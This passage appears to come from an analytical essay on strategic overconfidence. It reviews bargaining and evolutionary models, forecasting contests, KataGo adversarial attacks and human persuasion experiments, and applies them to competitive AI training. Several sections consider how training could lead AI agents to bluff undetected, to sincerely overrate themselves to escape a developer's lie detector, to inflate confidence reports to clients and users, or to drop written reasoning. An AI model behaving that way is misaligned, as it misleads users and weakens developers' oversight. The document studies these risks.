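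The theorem's conclusion can fail if the two sides start from different beliefs, as Fey and Ramsay acknowledge. In the dice game, if Alice and Bob are each convinced that a tie counts as their own win, both will play with a 6. Neither conviction came from information about the dice, so the other's willingness to play doesn't refute it. Sincere overconfidence can be like this, and the theorem doesn't rule out wars between agents that are overconfident in this way.

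Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), argue that war never occurs in this model because one side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their own model, one state makes a final offer to another that may be weak or strong. Suppose the second state would win a war with probability 0.5 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak opponent then accepts 0.4, while a strong one demands 0.6. If the first state thinks there is a 30% chance that its opponent is strong, it can offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 for certain. It can also offer 0.4, which leaves it with 0.6 if the opponent is weak and a war worth 0.2 to it if the opponent is strong. The lower offer earns it 0.48 on average, so it takes the risk. War occurs exactly when the first state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the second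 is strong enough to refuse it.

Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. The dispute is partly about what to call the cause. For judging AI agents, it matters more that the first state in the example above could be perfectly calibrated. If 30% of such opponents are strong, its estimate is right and it still ends up at war 30% of the time. A breakdown in talks between two AI agents would therefore not show that either was overconfident.

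Bias does seem to cause some real negotiations to fail. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments and a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Negotiators' views of what was fair favoured their own side. This bias caused impasses, and correcting it reduced them. The bias concerned fairness rather than the chance of winning, but it can shrink the range of acceptable deals just as overconfidence about winning can. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several studies of lawsuits in which litigants often failed to settle when both sides were optimistic. The bias was harmful in these cases, as it is in the example when errors are too large or the other side doesn't know about them.

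### What changes when rivals cannot see the bias

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out how much a bias depends on others seeing it. In their main example, two players each choose how much effort to put in, and each earns

(100 − s × rival's effort − own effort) × own effort

The 100 stands for any positive number, and s lies between −1 and 1. If s is positive, one player's effort hurts the other. An optimist overestimates the 100 and so tries harder.

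When s = 0.5, two accurate players each choose an effort of 40 and earn 1,600. If one player thinks the 100 is 105 and the other knows it, the optimist raises its effort to about 42.7 and the accurate player cuts back to 39.3. The optimist now earns about 1,607 and its rival 1,547. A small error barely lowers the optimist's earnings directly, because its effort is still close to the best choice, and the gain from the rival's cutback outweighs that loss. By the same reasoning, Heifetz and colleagues show in a companion paper that in almost every game, some amount of almost any kind of distortion benefits the player who has it.

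The bias also spreads. Whatever mixture of types the population starts with, if those that earn more always grow faster, everyone ends up with the same error:

100 × s² / (4 + 2s − s²)

For s = 0.5, the error settles at about 5.3 and each player earns about 1,551, less than the 1,600 they would earn if all were accurate. If s is −0.5, so that one player's effort helps the other, the error settles at about 9.1 and earnings rise from 4,444 to about 4,628.

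All this assumes that players can see each other's bias. Heifetz and colleagues also studied a version in which players see it in only some encounters but always know how common each bias is. With s = 0.5, the surviving error falls from 5.3 to about 2.6 if the bias is hidden half the time, and to about 0.5 if it is hidden nine times out of ten. If it is always hidden, accurate players take over. In the fighting game that Gannon and Zhang studied, however, overconfident agents could survive even when their bias was hidden, though they had no advantage.

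Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a related result in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), which allows players to have any preferences. When players can't see each other's preferences, a population is stable only if its members behave as they could in an equilibrium among players who understood their real payoffs. When everyone's preferences are visible, stable behaviour must be efficient, so players can sustain cooperation that would be unstable if their preferences were hidden.

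Visibility can favour distortions other than overconfidence. In a version of the effort game where players see the payoffs correctly but care about each other's earnings, Heifetz and colleagues find that moderate spite comes to prevail when effort hurts the rival. The rival retreats from a spiteful player for the same reason it retreats from an overconfident one.

An optimist keeps its advantage over rivals only if it also fails to learn from its results, since updating correctly would make its beliefs accurate. Heifetz and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence.

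### Believing a claim to hide the signs of lying

Agents would benefit from appearing to have a bias that they lacked, but Heifetz and colleagues note that others would ignore a mere announcement of one, for the same reason that rivals ignore declarations of resolve. They cite the economist Robert Frank, who argued that involuntary signs, such as a blush after lying, are more credible. A person who could control such reactions could lie safely, but that control might slow their reactions to predators and enemies.

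The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel took this idea further, arguing that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A liar may look nervous, try too hard to hide it, or struggle to keep the truth and the story apart. Someone who believes the story doesn't have these problems. If the story turns out to be false, others may also forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

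This argument depends on three premises: that liars show signs of lying, that others can detect those signs, and that holding a false belief does less harm than getting caught in a lie. Critics have attacked the second premise because people in laboratory studies are usually poor at spotting strangers' lies. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that people in these studies have little at stake and little chance to question the liar.

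Suppose a speaker gains 10 if listeners accept an inflated claim and loses 20 if they catch a lie. If listeners catch one lie in ten, bluffing gains 7 on average. A sincere believer gains the full 10, minus whatever is lost through bad decisions based on the false belief, so self-deception does better than bluffing only if that loss is below 3. If listeners catch one lie in a hundred, the loss must be below 0.3.

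### Applying the argument to AI

An AI that negotiates in writing has no facial expressions to reveal a lie, but its lies could still be detected from contradictory answers, from reasoning it writes out before it replies, or from its internal activity. Opponents usually see only the messages, so they can do little more than ask questions and look for contradictions. An opponent that is a copy of the same model may also have learned in training to recognize its own bluffs.

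Developers can see much more of an agent than its opponents can, so the pressure towards self-deception that Trivers and von Hippel describe would come from developers rather than rivals. Suppose developers rewarded an agent for winning but penalised it whenever a lie detector caught it bluffing. An agent that sincerely overrated its chances would keep the benefits of confidence and escape the penalty. Training could then favour false belief even if no opponent could spot a bluff. It could just as well favour bluffs that the detector misses, and the argument doesn't show which the agent would learn first.

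A false belief harms an agent more when it affects more of the agent's decisions. An agent that overrates itself in every decision will enter contests it should avoid and refuse deals it should take. But an AI might overrate itself only while negotiating and give accurate estimates in other settings. The error would then do the AI less harm and be harder to find by asking about it afterwards.

An AI can also make a commitment without any false belief. Schelling points out that people who negotiate through an agent can give it instructions it cannot change. In the example above, a company could forbid its AI to accept less than 0.6 and prove this to the other side. The AI would get 0.6 while knowing that its chance of winning a fight was 50%. The other side might then try to negotiate directly with the company, just as the seller of the house might approach the third party to the bet. If the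 company cannot prove what the instructions are, they are no more convincing than a bluff.

Listeners can also learn to discount confidence, though this objection is stronger for persuasion than for bargaining. Suppose speakers routinely overstate their chance of being right by 20 percentage points. Listeners who have learned this will treat a claim of 90% as 70%, without needing to know whether the speakers are lying or mistaken. Exaggeration then gains speakers nothing, but it may persist because listeners would treat an honest speaker's claim of 70% as 50%.

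In the bargaining example, B knows that A's real chance is 0.5 but concedes anyway because A will act on its false estimate. So a false belief helps in bargaining when the other side recognises it, whereas in persuasion it helps only while listeners mistake it for good judgement.

How long confidence stays persuasive depends on what listeners find out. A judge that learns afterwards who was right, and keeps training alongside the debaters, can work out how much to discount their confidence. If the judge stays fixed while the debaters train, they can keep exploiting whatever weight it gave to confidence at the start.

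## What competitive training rewards

In the models of contests and bargaining, whether overconfidence helps or harms an agent depends on the prize, the losses from conflict, the agents' errors in judging each other, and how much of each other's confidence they can see. Each of these factors has a counterpart in training, and developers set most of them when they decide how to score a game.

### Prizes, costs and visibility in training

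Here are three ways to train agents against each other. In a win-or-lose debate, the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. In a negotiation, two agents divide 100 points, and both get zero if they fail to agree. In a contest like Johnson and Fowler's, the prize is 100 points, and each side loses 40 if they fight.

| | Debate | Negotiation | Costly fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | The win | A larger share | 100 points |
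| Cost of conflict | None | The share an agent could have had | 40 points each |
| Likely error | How the judge will rule | How little the rival will accept | Which agent is stronger |
| What others see | Arguments and claims | Offers and messages | Claims to the prize |
| Choice that depends on confidence | How to argue | How much to demand | Whether to fight |

A debater can't stay out of a debate it expects to lose, so its estimate of its chances affects its reward only through how it argues. Two debaters that argue identically get the same reward, even if one privately puts its chance of winning at 50% and the other at 80%. But the confidence a debater expresses may matter a great deal, because the judge may respond to it.

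An agent in the negotiation has no fight to win, but it can still overestimate how much the other side will concede. Suppose a rival accepts a demand for x points with probability 1 − x/100. A demand for 50 earns 25 on average, which is the best possible, while a demand for 70 earns only 21. But if the rival is also learning, it may find that 30 points are better than none and begin to accept, and then demanding 70 earns 70.

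In the game with costly fights, an agent can gain slightly from overrating itself if its rival sometimes gives way. An agent with a 30% chance of winning gets 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 points on average from a fight. If the rival gives way one time in ten, claiming the prize earns 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 point on average, which is slightly better than staying out. An accurate agent would make the same claim if it knew how often rivals give way.

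A game's scoring matters more than its name. Liu and colleagues trained models on a negotiation scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Stratagem* (2026) describes a game with the same name as theirs, in which two players with opposing preferences trade tokens of wood and gold. Some trades in real negotiations benefit both sides, but Liu's scoring cannot reward both, so a model trained on it learns to come out ahead of its counterpart. In *EpiAgent* (2026), by contrast, agents play a bargaining game in which they have to weigh their own gain against the risk that talks break down. Training language models by self-play is now common. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares its method with four earlier self-play methods, on tasks that include a negotiation with private valuations.

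In self-play, an agent's opponent is a copy of it. Over many games, the opponent learns how boldly such agents usually behave, but it cannot tell in advance when the agent will be bolder than usual. In Heifetz and colleagues' model, accurate players take over under similar conditions. But an opponent that trains for a long time against one unchanging agent can learn that agent's habits. A lasting bias could then deter the opponent, as in the models where rivals see each other's confidence.

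### How a win reinforces what came before it

Liu and colleagues train their models with a policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each response in a game, the update is

(the change that makes this response more likely) × (R − b)

where R is the result of the whole game and b is the average result so far for that game and seat. If the model did better than average, all its responses in that game become more likely. If it did worse, they all become less likely. Every response gets the same R, so after a win, the update reinforces a debater's false statements as strongly as its true ones.

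Over many games, luck averages out, and training reinforces statements that make winning more likely. Suppose a model claims certainty in half its opening statements and hedges in the other half, and that a certain opening beats a hedged one 60% of the time. Against copies that also mix the two, certain openings win 55% of debates and hedged ones win 45%. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, certain openings average +0.1 and hedged ones −0.1, so certainty becomes more common. Once every opening claims certainty, each side wins half the time again. But a model that went back to hedging would win only 40% of its debates, so the claims of certainty persist.

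A statement's truth affects this process only if it affects who wins the debate. If the judge can check claims and marks down the false ones, those claims lose debates and the same update makes them rarer.

In Liu and colleagues' system, each response consists of written reasoning followed by a move. The opponent sees only the move, but the update also applies to the reasoning. Suppose a negotiator holds out for more in two games and succeeds in both. In one game it reasoned that it was likely to get its way, and in the other that its chances were poor but holding out might work anyway. The update makes both lines of reasoning more likely. If they lead to the same moves equally often, the reward favours neither sincere error nor bluffing, and which becomes common may depend on the model's habits from earlier training.

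Competitive training can also remove the written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out the separate average for each seat, their models began producing empty reasoning traces after about 200 training steps. A model in that state writes no estimate of its chances that anyone could inspect.

### How much to inflate a report

A simple model shows how far reports should rise when confidence helps an agent but errors cost it something. Suppose an agent with a true chance of success p reports a chance of q to a client who is choosing between agents. Each unit of q raises the probability that the client chooses it by s, and this is worth 1 point to the agent. Developers later compare the report with what happened and subtract w times the squared error. Apart from amounts that the report can't change, the agent's average reward is

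sq − w(q − p)²

Raising q a little gains s per unit and costs 2w(q − p) per unit. The two balance at

q = p + s/(2w)

If s = 0.3 and w = 1, the best report is 0.15 above the true chance of success, so an agent with a 60% chance scores best by reporting 75%. This raises its chance of selection by 4.5 percentage points, worth 0.045 points, and adds 0.0225 to its average penalty. Raising the penalty weight w to 3 cuts the inflation to 0.05. Some developers add penalties like this one, but a pure win-or-lose debate has none, so w = 0 and the best report is 100% whatever the true chance.

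The inflation is the same for every p, except that a report can't exceed 100%. A client who knew s and w could therefore subtract 0.15 from each report to recover most agents' true chances, like the listeners who learn to discount confident speakers.

This model predicts that agents will inflate their reports, but it doesn't predict what they will believe. An agent that estimates 60% and reports 75% earns the same reward as one that sincerely estimates 75%, just as a false belief and a bolder rule earn the same reward in Johnson and Fowler's contest. The two agents would behave differently if they also used their estimates to make other decisions, such as which jobs to accept.

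### Contests that reward only the best forecaster

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the highest average score for reporting their true probabilities. A common example is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of 1 − (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Such a rule encourages honest reports only if forecasters are trying to maximize their average score. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

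*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and one prize. One forecaster thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and a second thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report anything above 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Reporting 95%, for example, lowers their expected quadratic score only from 0.84 to 0.8175 but quadruples their expected chance of winning the prize. The second forecaster then has a reason to report more than 95%.

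Real competitors choose their forecasts strategically. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled each team's chance of winning, separately modelled what the other contestants would submit, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. That entry could differ from Landgraf's own estimates of the teams' chances. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggerating forecasts in this way can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident.

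Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give forecasters a strict incentive for honesty in every case unless it picks the winner partly at random. Without randomness, there are only finitely many ways to assign the prize to outcomes, but infinitely many possible reports, so some false reports must do as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of the prize can be

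½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score)

In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% now expects to win 50.5% of the time by honestly reporting 80% and 49.4% by reporting 95%. The worse forecaster often wins a lottery over a single event, but if there are many unrelated events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins most of them. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

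Developers who test several agents and keep only the top scorer are running a contest of this kind, even if none of the agents tries to win it. Suppose four cautious models always score 50, while four bold ones score 80 or 10 with equal probability. The bold models average only 45, but one of them comes top unless all four score 10, which happens one time in sixteen. Van Veelen and Nowak's roulette players rise to the top in the same way. More testing weakens the effect. If the developers average each model's scores over 100 independent tests, a bold model comes top only about a quarter of the time, and with 400 tests, about 1% of the time.

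Luck also inflates the winner's record. If eight equally able models each play 20 games with even chances, the one with the most wins will have about 13 on average. If that model learned its chance of winning from its record, it would expect to win about 65% of its games, though its true chance was still 50%. Selection would then have raised its held confidence as well as its boldness, although results from new games would correct that confidence.

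### What pushes estimates towards accuracy

Some competitive systems contain a component that only makes forecasts. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has a neural network with two main outputs. One proposes moves, and the other, called the value estimate, gives the chance of winning from the current position. Training adjusts the value estimate to match who won each self-play game. If the estimate were 80% in positions that led to a win only half the time, training would lower it. The program also uses the value estimate to compare possible moves, so errors in it can lead to bad moves.

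The language models that Liu and colleagues trained have no such part. The training software accurately records how often each seat wins, as the average b in the update rule, but it doesn't pass this number to the model or reward the model for estimating it.

*EpiAgent* adds something closer to a value estimate. Its language model first guesses the other player's private information, such as a hidden card, and then uses that guess to choose an action. Training alternates between the two steps, which have separate rewards. A guess earns more if it helps predict what the agent observes next, and an action earns more if it leads to a better result in the game. The method beat an otherwise comparable agent without the separate guessing step, and the guesses became more accurate over training. A false guess that led to bold play that succeeded would earn nothing extra in the guessing step. The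 guesses are about the opponent, not the agent's own chances, but in a card game, overestimating one's chances often means underestimating the opponent's hand.

Outcomes don't always correct an agent's inflated view of itself. *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence* (Ba and Gindin, 2021) studies agents that are certain of an inflated estimate of their own ability and learn about everything else from results. Suppose output equals ability plus the quality of a project, and both are really 5. An agent that is sure its ability is 7 sees an output of 10 and concludes that the project's quality is 3. Its forecasts of output are then exactly right, so further results give it no reason to revise its estimate of its ability.

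Two overconfident agents can push each other's beliefs further from the truth. Ba and Gindin describe two overconfident engineers who respond to a seemingly poor project by working harder. Because they overestimate their own ability, the extra work produces less than they expect, so each thinks less of the project and works harder still. Both may still end up better off, because each benefits from the other's effort.

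Self-play could hide a similar error. An agent that overrates its own skill and that of its copies by the same amount will correctly forecast an even game. Its mistake would show only against an unfamiliar opponent, which it would expect to beat more often than it does.

### Bluffing without misjudging the cards

Poker programs show that competition can produce excellent bluffing without inflated beliefs. The reason is easiest to see in Kuhn poker, a game played with only a King, a Queen and a Jack. Two players each put 1 into the pot and receive one card. If the first player checks (doesn't bet), the second may bet 1 more. In the optimal strategy, the second player then always bets with the King and bets with the Jack a third of the time.

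An opponent holding the Queen knows that this bet comes from a King three times out of four. Calling costs 1 and wins the 3 already in the pot one time in four, so it breaks even on average, and the opponent cannot profit by always calling or always folding. A player betting with the Jack knows that it will lose if the opponent calls, even though its bet implies a 75% chance of beating the Queen. If it mistook its Jack for a King, it would bet every time, and opponents could profit by calling more often.

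Full-scale poker programs work on the same principle. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which learned six-player poker through self-play. It began by playing at random. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much more or less it would have won with each alternative action, and became more likely to choose the better ones. During a real game, Pluribus first computes how it would act with every hand it could be holding, balancing bluffs with bets on strong hands so that opponents can't tell which it has. It then chooses an action for its actual hand. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five elite professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, a very high rate.

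Pluribus is good evidence that winning does not require self-deception, even in a game full of deception, but it is weaker evidence about what language models would learn. The rules of poker fix the value of a hand, and Pluribus computes its strategy with the actual cards, so training can do little to distort how it values them. A language model in a debate or negotiation has to learn to estimate how strong its position is, and the same training that rewards its bold claims may change that estimate.

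### Where self-play has never been

A value estimate can be accurate in the positions that training covers and badly wrong elsewhere. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, and 72% when it examined 10 million. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect.

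KataGo was extremely overconfident in these games. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues found that the error of its forecasts in lost games stayed far above its usual level in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves from the end. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

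This overconfidence is sincere in that KataGo uses the estimate internally to choose its moves, not to impress an opponent or judge. But it isn't strategic, because the error made KataGo lose. KataGo had encountered too few positions of this kind in self-play to learn how they end. The case shows how the pressure towards accuracy can fail, but it gives no reason to think that competition favours inflated estimates.

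KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that arise during the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- Training on the dangerous positions stopped the original attacker completely. After further training, which took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the attacker won 92% of its games. Another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
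- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a defender that rarely lost to the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. This attacker won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096, but the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% at 65,536.
- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, did not remove the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

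The transformer result suggests that the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because an equally strong opponent with the same way of choosing moves gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents and attacks. The KataGo project has released stronger networks since then, most recently in April 2026, but its update log doesn't mention the ring attack. The networks' strength ratings may also be slightly inflated, according to KataGo's training site, because the networks have played only other KataGo networks.

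A language model trained only against copies of itself could have the same problem. It might predict its results against those copies accurately but be far too confident against a person or another company's model. Competition would have caused this overconfidence only indirectly, by limiting which opponents the model trained against, and more varied opponents should reduce it. If the overconfidence instead came from a reward for looking certain, more varied opponents would help only if some of them were not swayed by it.

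## Experiments with people who compete or persuade

Researchers first developed theories of strategic overconfidence to explain human and animal behaviour, and have since tested them on people. They typically give a random half of the participants a reason to appear capable, then compare how capable the two halves think they are. Participants may bluff to a rival or a customer, so in the better experiments researchers ask them privately and pay them for accurate answers.

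### Contests that rivals can avoid

In *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence*, Brilon, Grassi and colleagues (2024) compared two laboratory environments. In one, participants had an incentive to overstate their ability, because doing so could deter competitors and let them avoid a contest. The other removed this incentive. When the researchers measured confidence afterwards, overconfidence had persisted among participants with the incentive and vanished among those without it.

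Competition may therefore preserve overconfidence that it did not create. If ordinary training had made a language model overconfident, the model might lose that bias in contests that test its ability but keep it in contests where rivals back down.

Brilon and colleagues found three reasons why the bias persisted. One is that participants who won unopposed updated their confidence as if they had won a real contest. But if a rival withdraws because the winner exaggerated, the win is no evidence of ability.

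The equivalent in a training log is a game that the opponent abandons but the log records as an ordinary win. Suppose an agent opens 100 games with an inflated claim. Sixty opponents withdraw, and the agent wins 20 of the other 40 games. The log then shows 80 wins in 100 games, although the agent won only half the games it played out. A forecaster trained on this log would learn to predict an 80% chance of winning. That forecast would be accurate as long as opponents kept withdrawing at that rate, but 30 points too high against an opponent that stayed. Developers could avoid this error by recording whether each opponent competed.

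Participants who won a contest unopposed became more confident, but those who stayed out did not revise their confidence at all. Similarly, a training log that left out the games an agent declined would omit many that the agent would have lost.

People who received inflated claims also became more confident in themselves. In self-play, a model reads claims written by its own copy, so a similar effect could reinforce itself.

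Poor results don't always correct overconfidence. *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, a summary of research at the Swiss university UniDistance Suisse, describes a simulated labour market in which earnings depended on ability and the returns to effort. Overconfident participants blamed poor early results on low returns to effort and worked less. The engineers in Ba and Gindin's model made the same kind of mistake but responded by working harder.

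People also adjust their claims of confidence to suit the contest. In *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven had participants exchange statements about how well they had done on an IQ test, in tournaments won by the higher scorer. Men inflated their statements when it helped to deter a rival, and both men and women understated their confidence when it helped to lure a rival into competing. This looks more like bluffing than self-deception, though the researchers say the overstatement may be unconscious. They also suggest that people used to exaggerating where it works may do so in similar situations where it doesn't help. An AI agent trained to deter opponents might likewise overstate its confidence to users.

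### Private beliefs before a persuasion attempt

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested whether people privately become more confident when they expect to persuade someone. Their 288 participants took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group. The payment scheme made an honest estimate the best strategy.

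Since half the people in each group are in the top two, the average estimate should be 50%. It was 57.8% among participants who didn't know about the interviews and 62.0% among those who expected them. Expecting to persuade added about 4 points to an existing overconfidence of about 8. This difference is not statistically significant without one participant, who estimated 5%. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference of 6.4 points, and the difference across both samples was about 6.

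The researchers then tested whether private confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave each candidate feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some candidates became more confident than others by chance. In the interview, the candidate said one sentence stating a probability of being in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study the candidate's face and body language. A 10-point rise in private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 3.2 points. The effect was still 2.9 points after the researchers controlled for the stated probability.

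Employers therefore seem to have detected private confidence from something other than the words, as Trivers's theory of self-deception requires. The researchers gave some employers a short lesson in spotting liars. Those employers seemed to recognise real ability and ignore private confidence, but a fault in the randomisation makes that result hard to interpret.

Written persuasion is closer to what language models do. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (*Strategically delusional*, 2019) gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test with 30 scored questions. Half wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well and then estimated their scores, with a reward for accuracy. The other half estimated their scores before writing. The two groups had scored about the same, but the essay-first group estimated 23.2 correct answers and the other group 22.5.

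Both groups had underestimated their scores, the essay-first group by 0.6 answers and the other by 1.4. Preparing to persuade therefore made people more confident and more accurate about their scores. But both groups overestimated the percentage of participants they had beaten, by an average of 23 percentage points in the essay-first group and 19 in the other.

Soldà and colleagues also let some participants choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. People preparing to persuade had answered 80% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67% for people preparing to estimate their scores. The researchers see this as a biased search for good news. But online, the persuaders had done about as well on their chosen questions as they had overall, while the other group chose questions it had found harder. A laboratory repeat with 100 students was the only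 experiment in which persuaders chose questions on which they had done better than usual.

Other laboratory results were also mixed. Persuaders overestimated their scores by 1.3 answers while the other group underestimated theirs by 1.6, a significant difference. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the scores or ranks they estimated. The researchers had also predicted that people free to choose their feedback would inflate their beliefs more, but the online study gave no clear evidence of this.

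Online reviewers guessed scores about half an answer higher for the essay-first group. Soldà and colleagues conclude that private confidence makes people more persuasive, but that conclusion assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only through confidence. People who had just tried to estimate their scores accurately may have written more modest essays for that reason. The evidence that false belief helps people persuade others is therefore weaker for writing than for face-to-face meetings.

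### Debaters who come to believe their side

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied the question at four international debating competitions. Organisers assigned each team a side at random and gave it 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters on 19 motions, just before and just after the debates, and rewarded accurate estimates.

Before anyone spoke, debaters assigned to support the motion thought that facts favouring it were 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chance of winning most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms about 6 points higher than their opponents did, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances summed to about 106%. These estimates excluded the debaters' own debate, so the gap reflects confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. In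 Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the language models' estimates summed to 128%, but the models were predicting the results of their own debates.

A debater who was only bluffing would have had no reason to misreport these estimates, since misreporting lowered the expected reward. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this change was not statistically significant. But even when the prize was €50, the biased estimates cost debaters only about €2 on average compared with neutral adjudicators.

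An hour of argument didn't bring the two sides' views closer together either, although debaters learned more arguments for the other side. The gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large at the end of the qualifying rounds, on the second day. More experienced debaters had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points instead of 10, but were just as biased about their side's chances. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received higher scores, which suggests believing the case helped them argue it.

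These effects are small compared with most laboratory results. The table gives them in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely answers vary.

| Experiment | Belief or choice measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both samples | Chance of being in the top two | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues, online | Number of correct answers | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Facts that favour one's side | 0.26 |
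| Schwardmann and colleagues | One's side's chances in other debates | 0.23 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Donations to a charity that fits one's side | 0.05, not significant |

Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed seven earlier laboratory studies, including the first two in the table, and found an average effect of 0.87. They suggest that laboratory studies may have used more polarising topics, and that journals may have favoured striking results. They knew of only one exact replication among these studies. It repeated an experiment in which people negotiated over a fictitious trial and became biased towards the side they were to argue. In the replication, the effect fell from 1.09 to 0.65 for views of a fair settlement, and from 0.93 to 0.39 for predictions of the judge's decision.

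### Advisers who compete for customers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had participants sell advice to other participants. In one experiment, several advisers competed for customers. In another, the researchers paired each adviser with one customer. Advisers expressed too much confidence in both experiments, which helped them sell, and competition increased their overconfidence.

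*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, an investment blog's repost of a press report, gives more detail on an experiment of this kind by Moore. Customers guessed people's weights from photographs and could buy advice. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when each customer could only accept or refuse a single adviser's advice.

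The advisers' sales don't show whether they believed their increasingly precise answers or had learned that precise answers sell. The comparison between markets is more useful for AI training. A model that competes with others for the same user's approval may face more pressure to sound certain than one the user can only accept or reject.

In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined when such penalties work. It considered two hypotheses: that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, and that they trust advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy. It found that people fall back on confidence when feedback on accuracy is unavailable or costly. Exaggeration should therefore work best on questions where the audience rarely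 learns the answer.

### Confidence in a negotiation

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, measured how confidence affects both sides of a conflict, which the persuasion experiments did not. They paired 298 students in France, and each pair earned a joint prize by answering quiz questions. Each student then received private feedback on whether they had outperformed their partner. The feedback was correct three times out of four. The pair had to decide who would take 70% of the prize and who would take 30%. If they were still arguing after three minutes, the prize shrank to nothing over the next 30 seconds.

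| Feedback | Average share of the original prize |
|---|---|
| Good for both | 27% each |
| Good for one, bad for the other | 44% for the student with good news, 36% for the other |
| Bad for both | 39% each |

When a student's partner had received good news, the student did better after receiving bad news, because two confident students often held out while the prize shrank. When the partner had received bad news, the student did better after good news. Students who had actually performed better were more likely to receive good news, but the pattern remained when the researchers isolated the effect of random errors in the feedback. Gannon and Zhang's model has the same pattern when agents can see each other's beliefs.

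However, if students care only about doing better than their partner, confidence helps them regardless of what the partner believes, because it raises their share of whatever is left. As in Ludwig and colleagues' contests of effort, scoring agents only by their lead would reward confidence, even though confidence here would destroy much of the prize. Students who declared that they would not back down also did better than their partners without earning more overall, so a bold message may have some of the same effects as a confident belief.

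Good news gave these students a reason to be more confident, so they were not necessarily making a mistake. The experiment provides evidence about how confidence affects bargaining, but not about whether bargaining makes people overrate themselves.

### What could carry over to AI

Developers can train AI models with incentives much like those in these experiments. They can reward a model for sales, votes, or a larger share than its rival gets, and can let opponents withdraw. But most of the experiments lasted about an hour and tested tendencies that participants already had, so they don't show that a long series of contests would create such tendencies in a system without them. The advisers became increasingly precise over repeated rounds, which is closer to what happens in training, but this is evidence only about the confidence they expressed.

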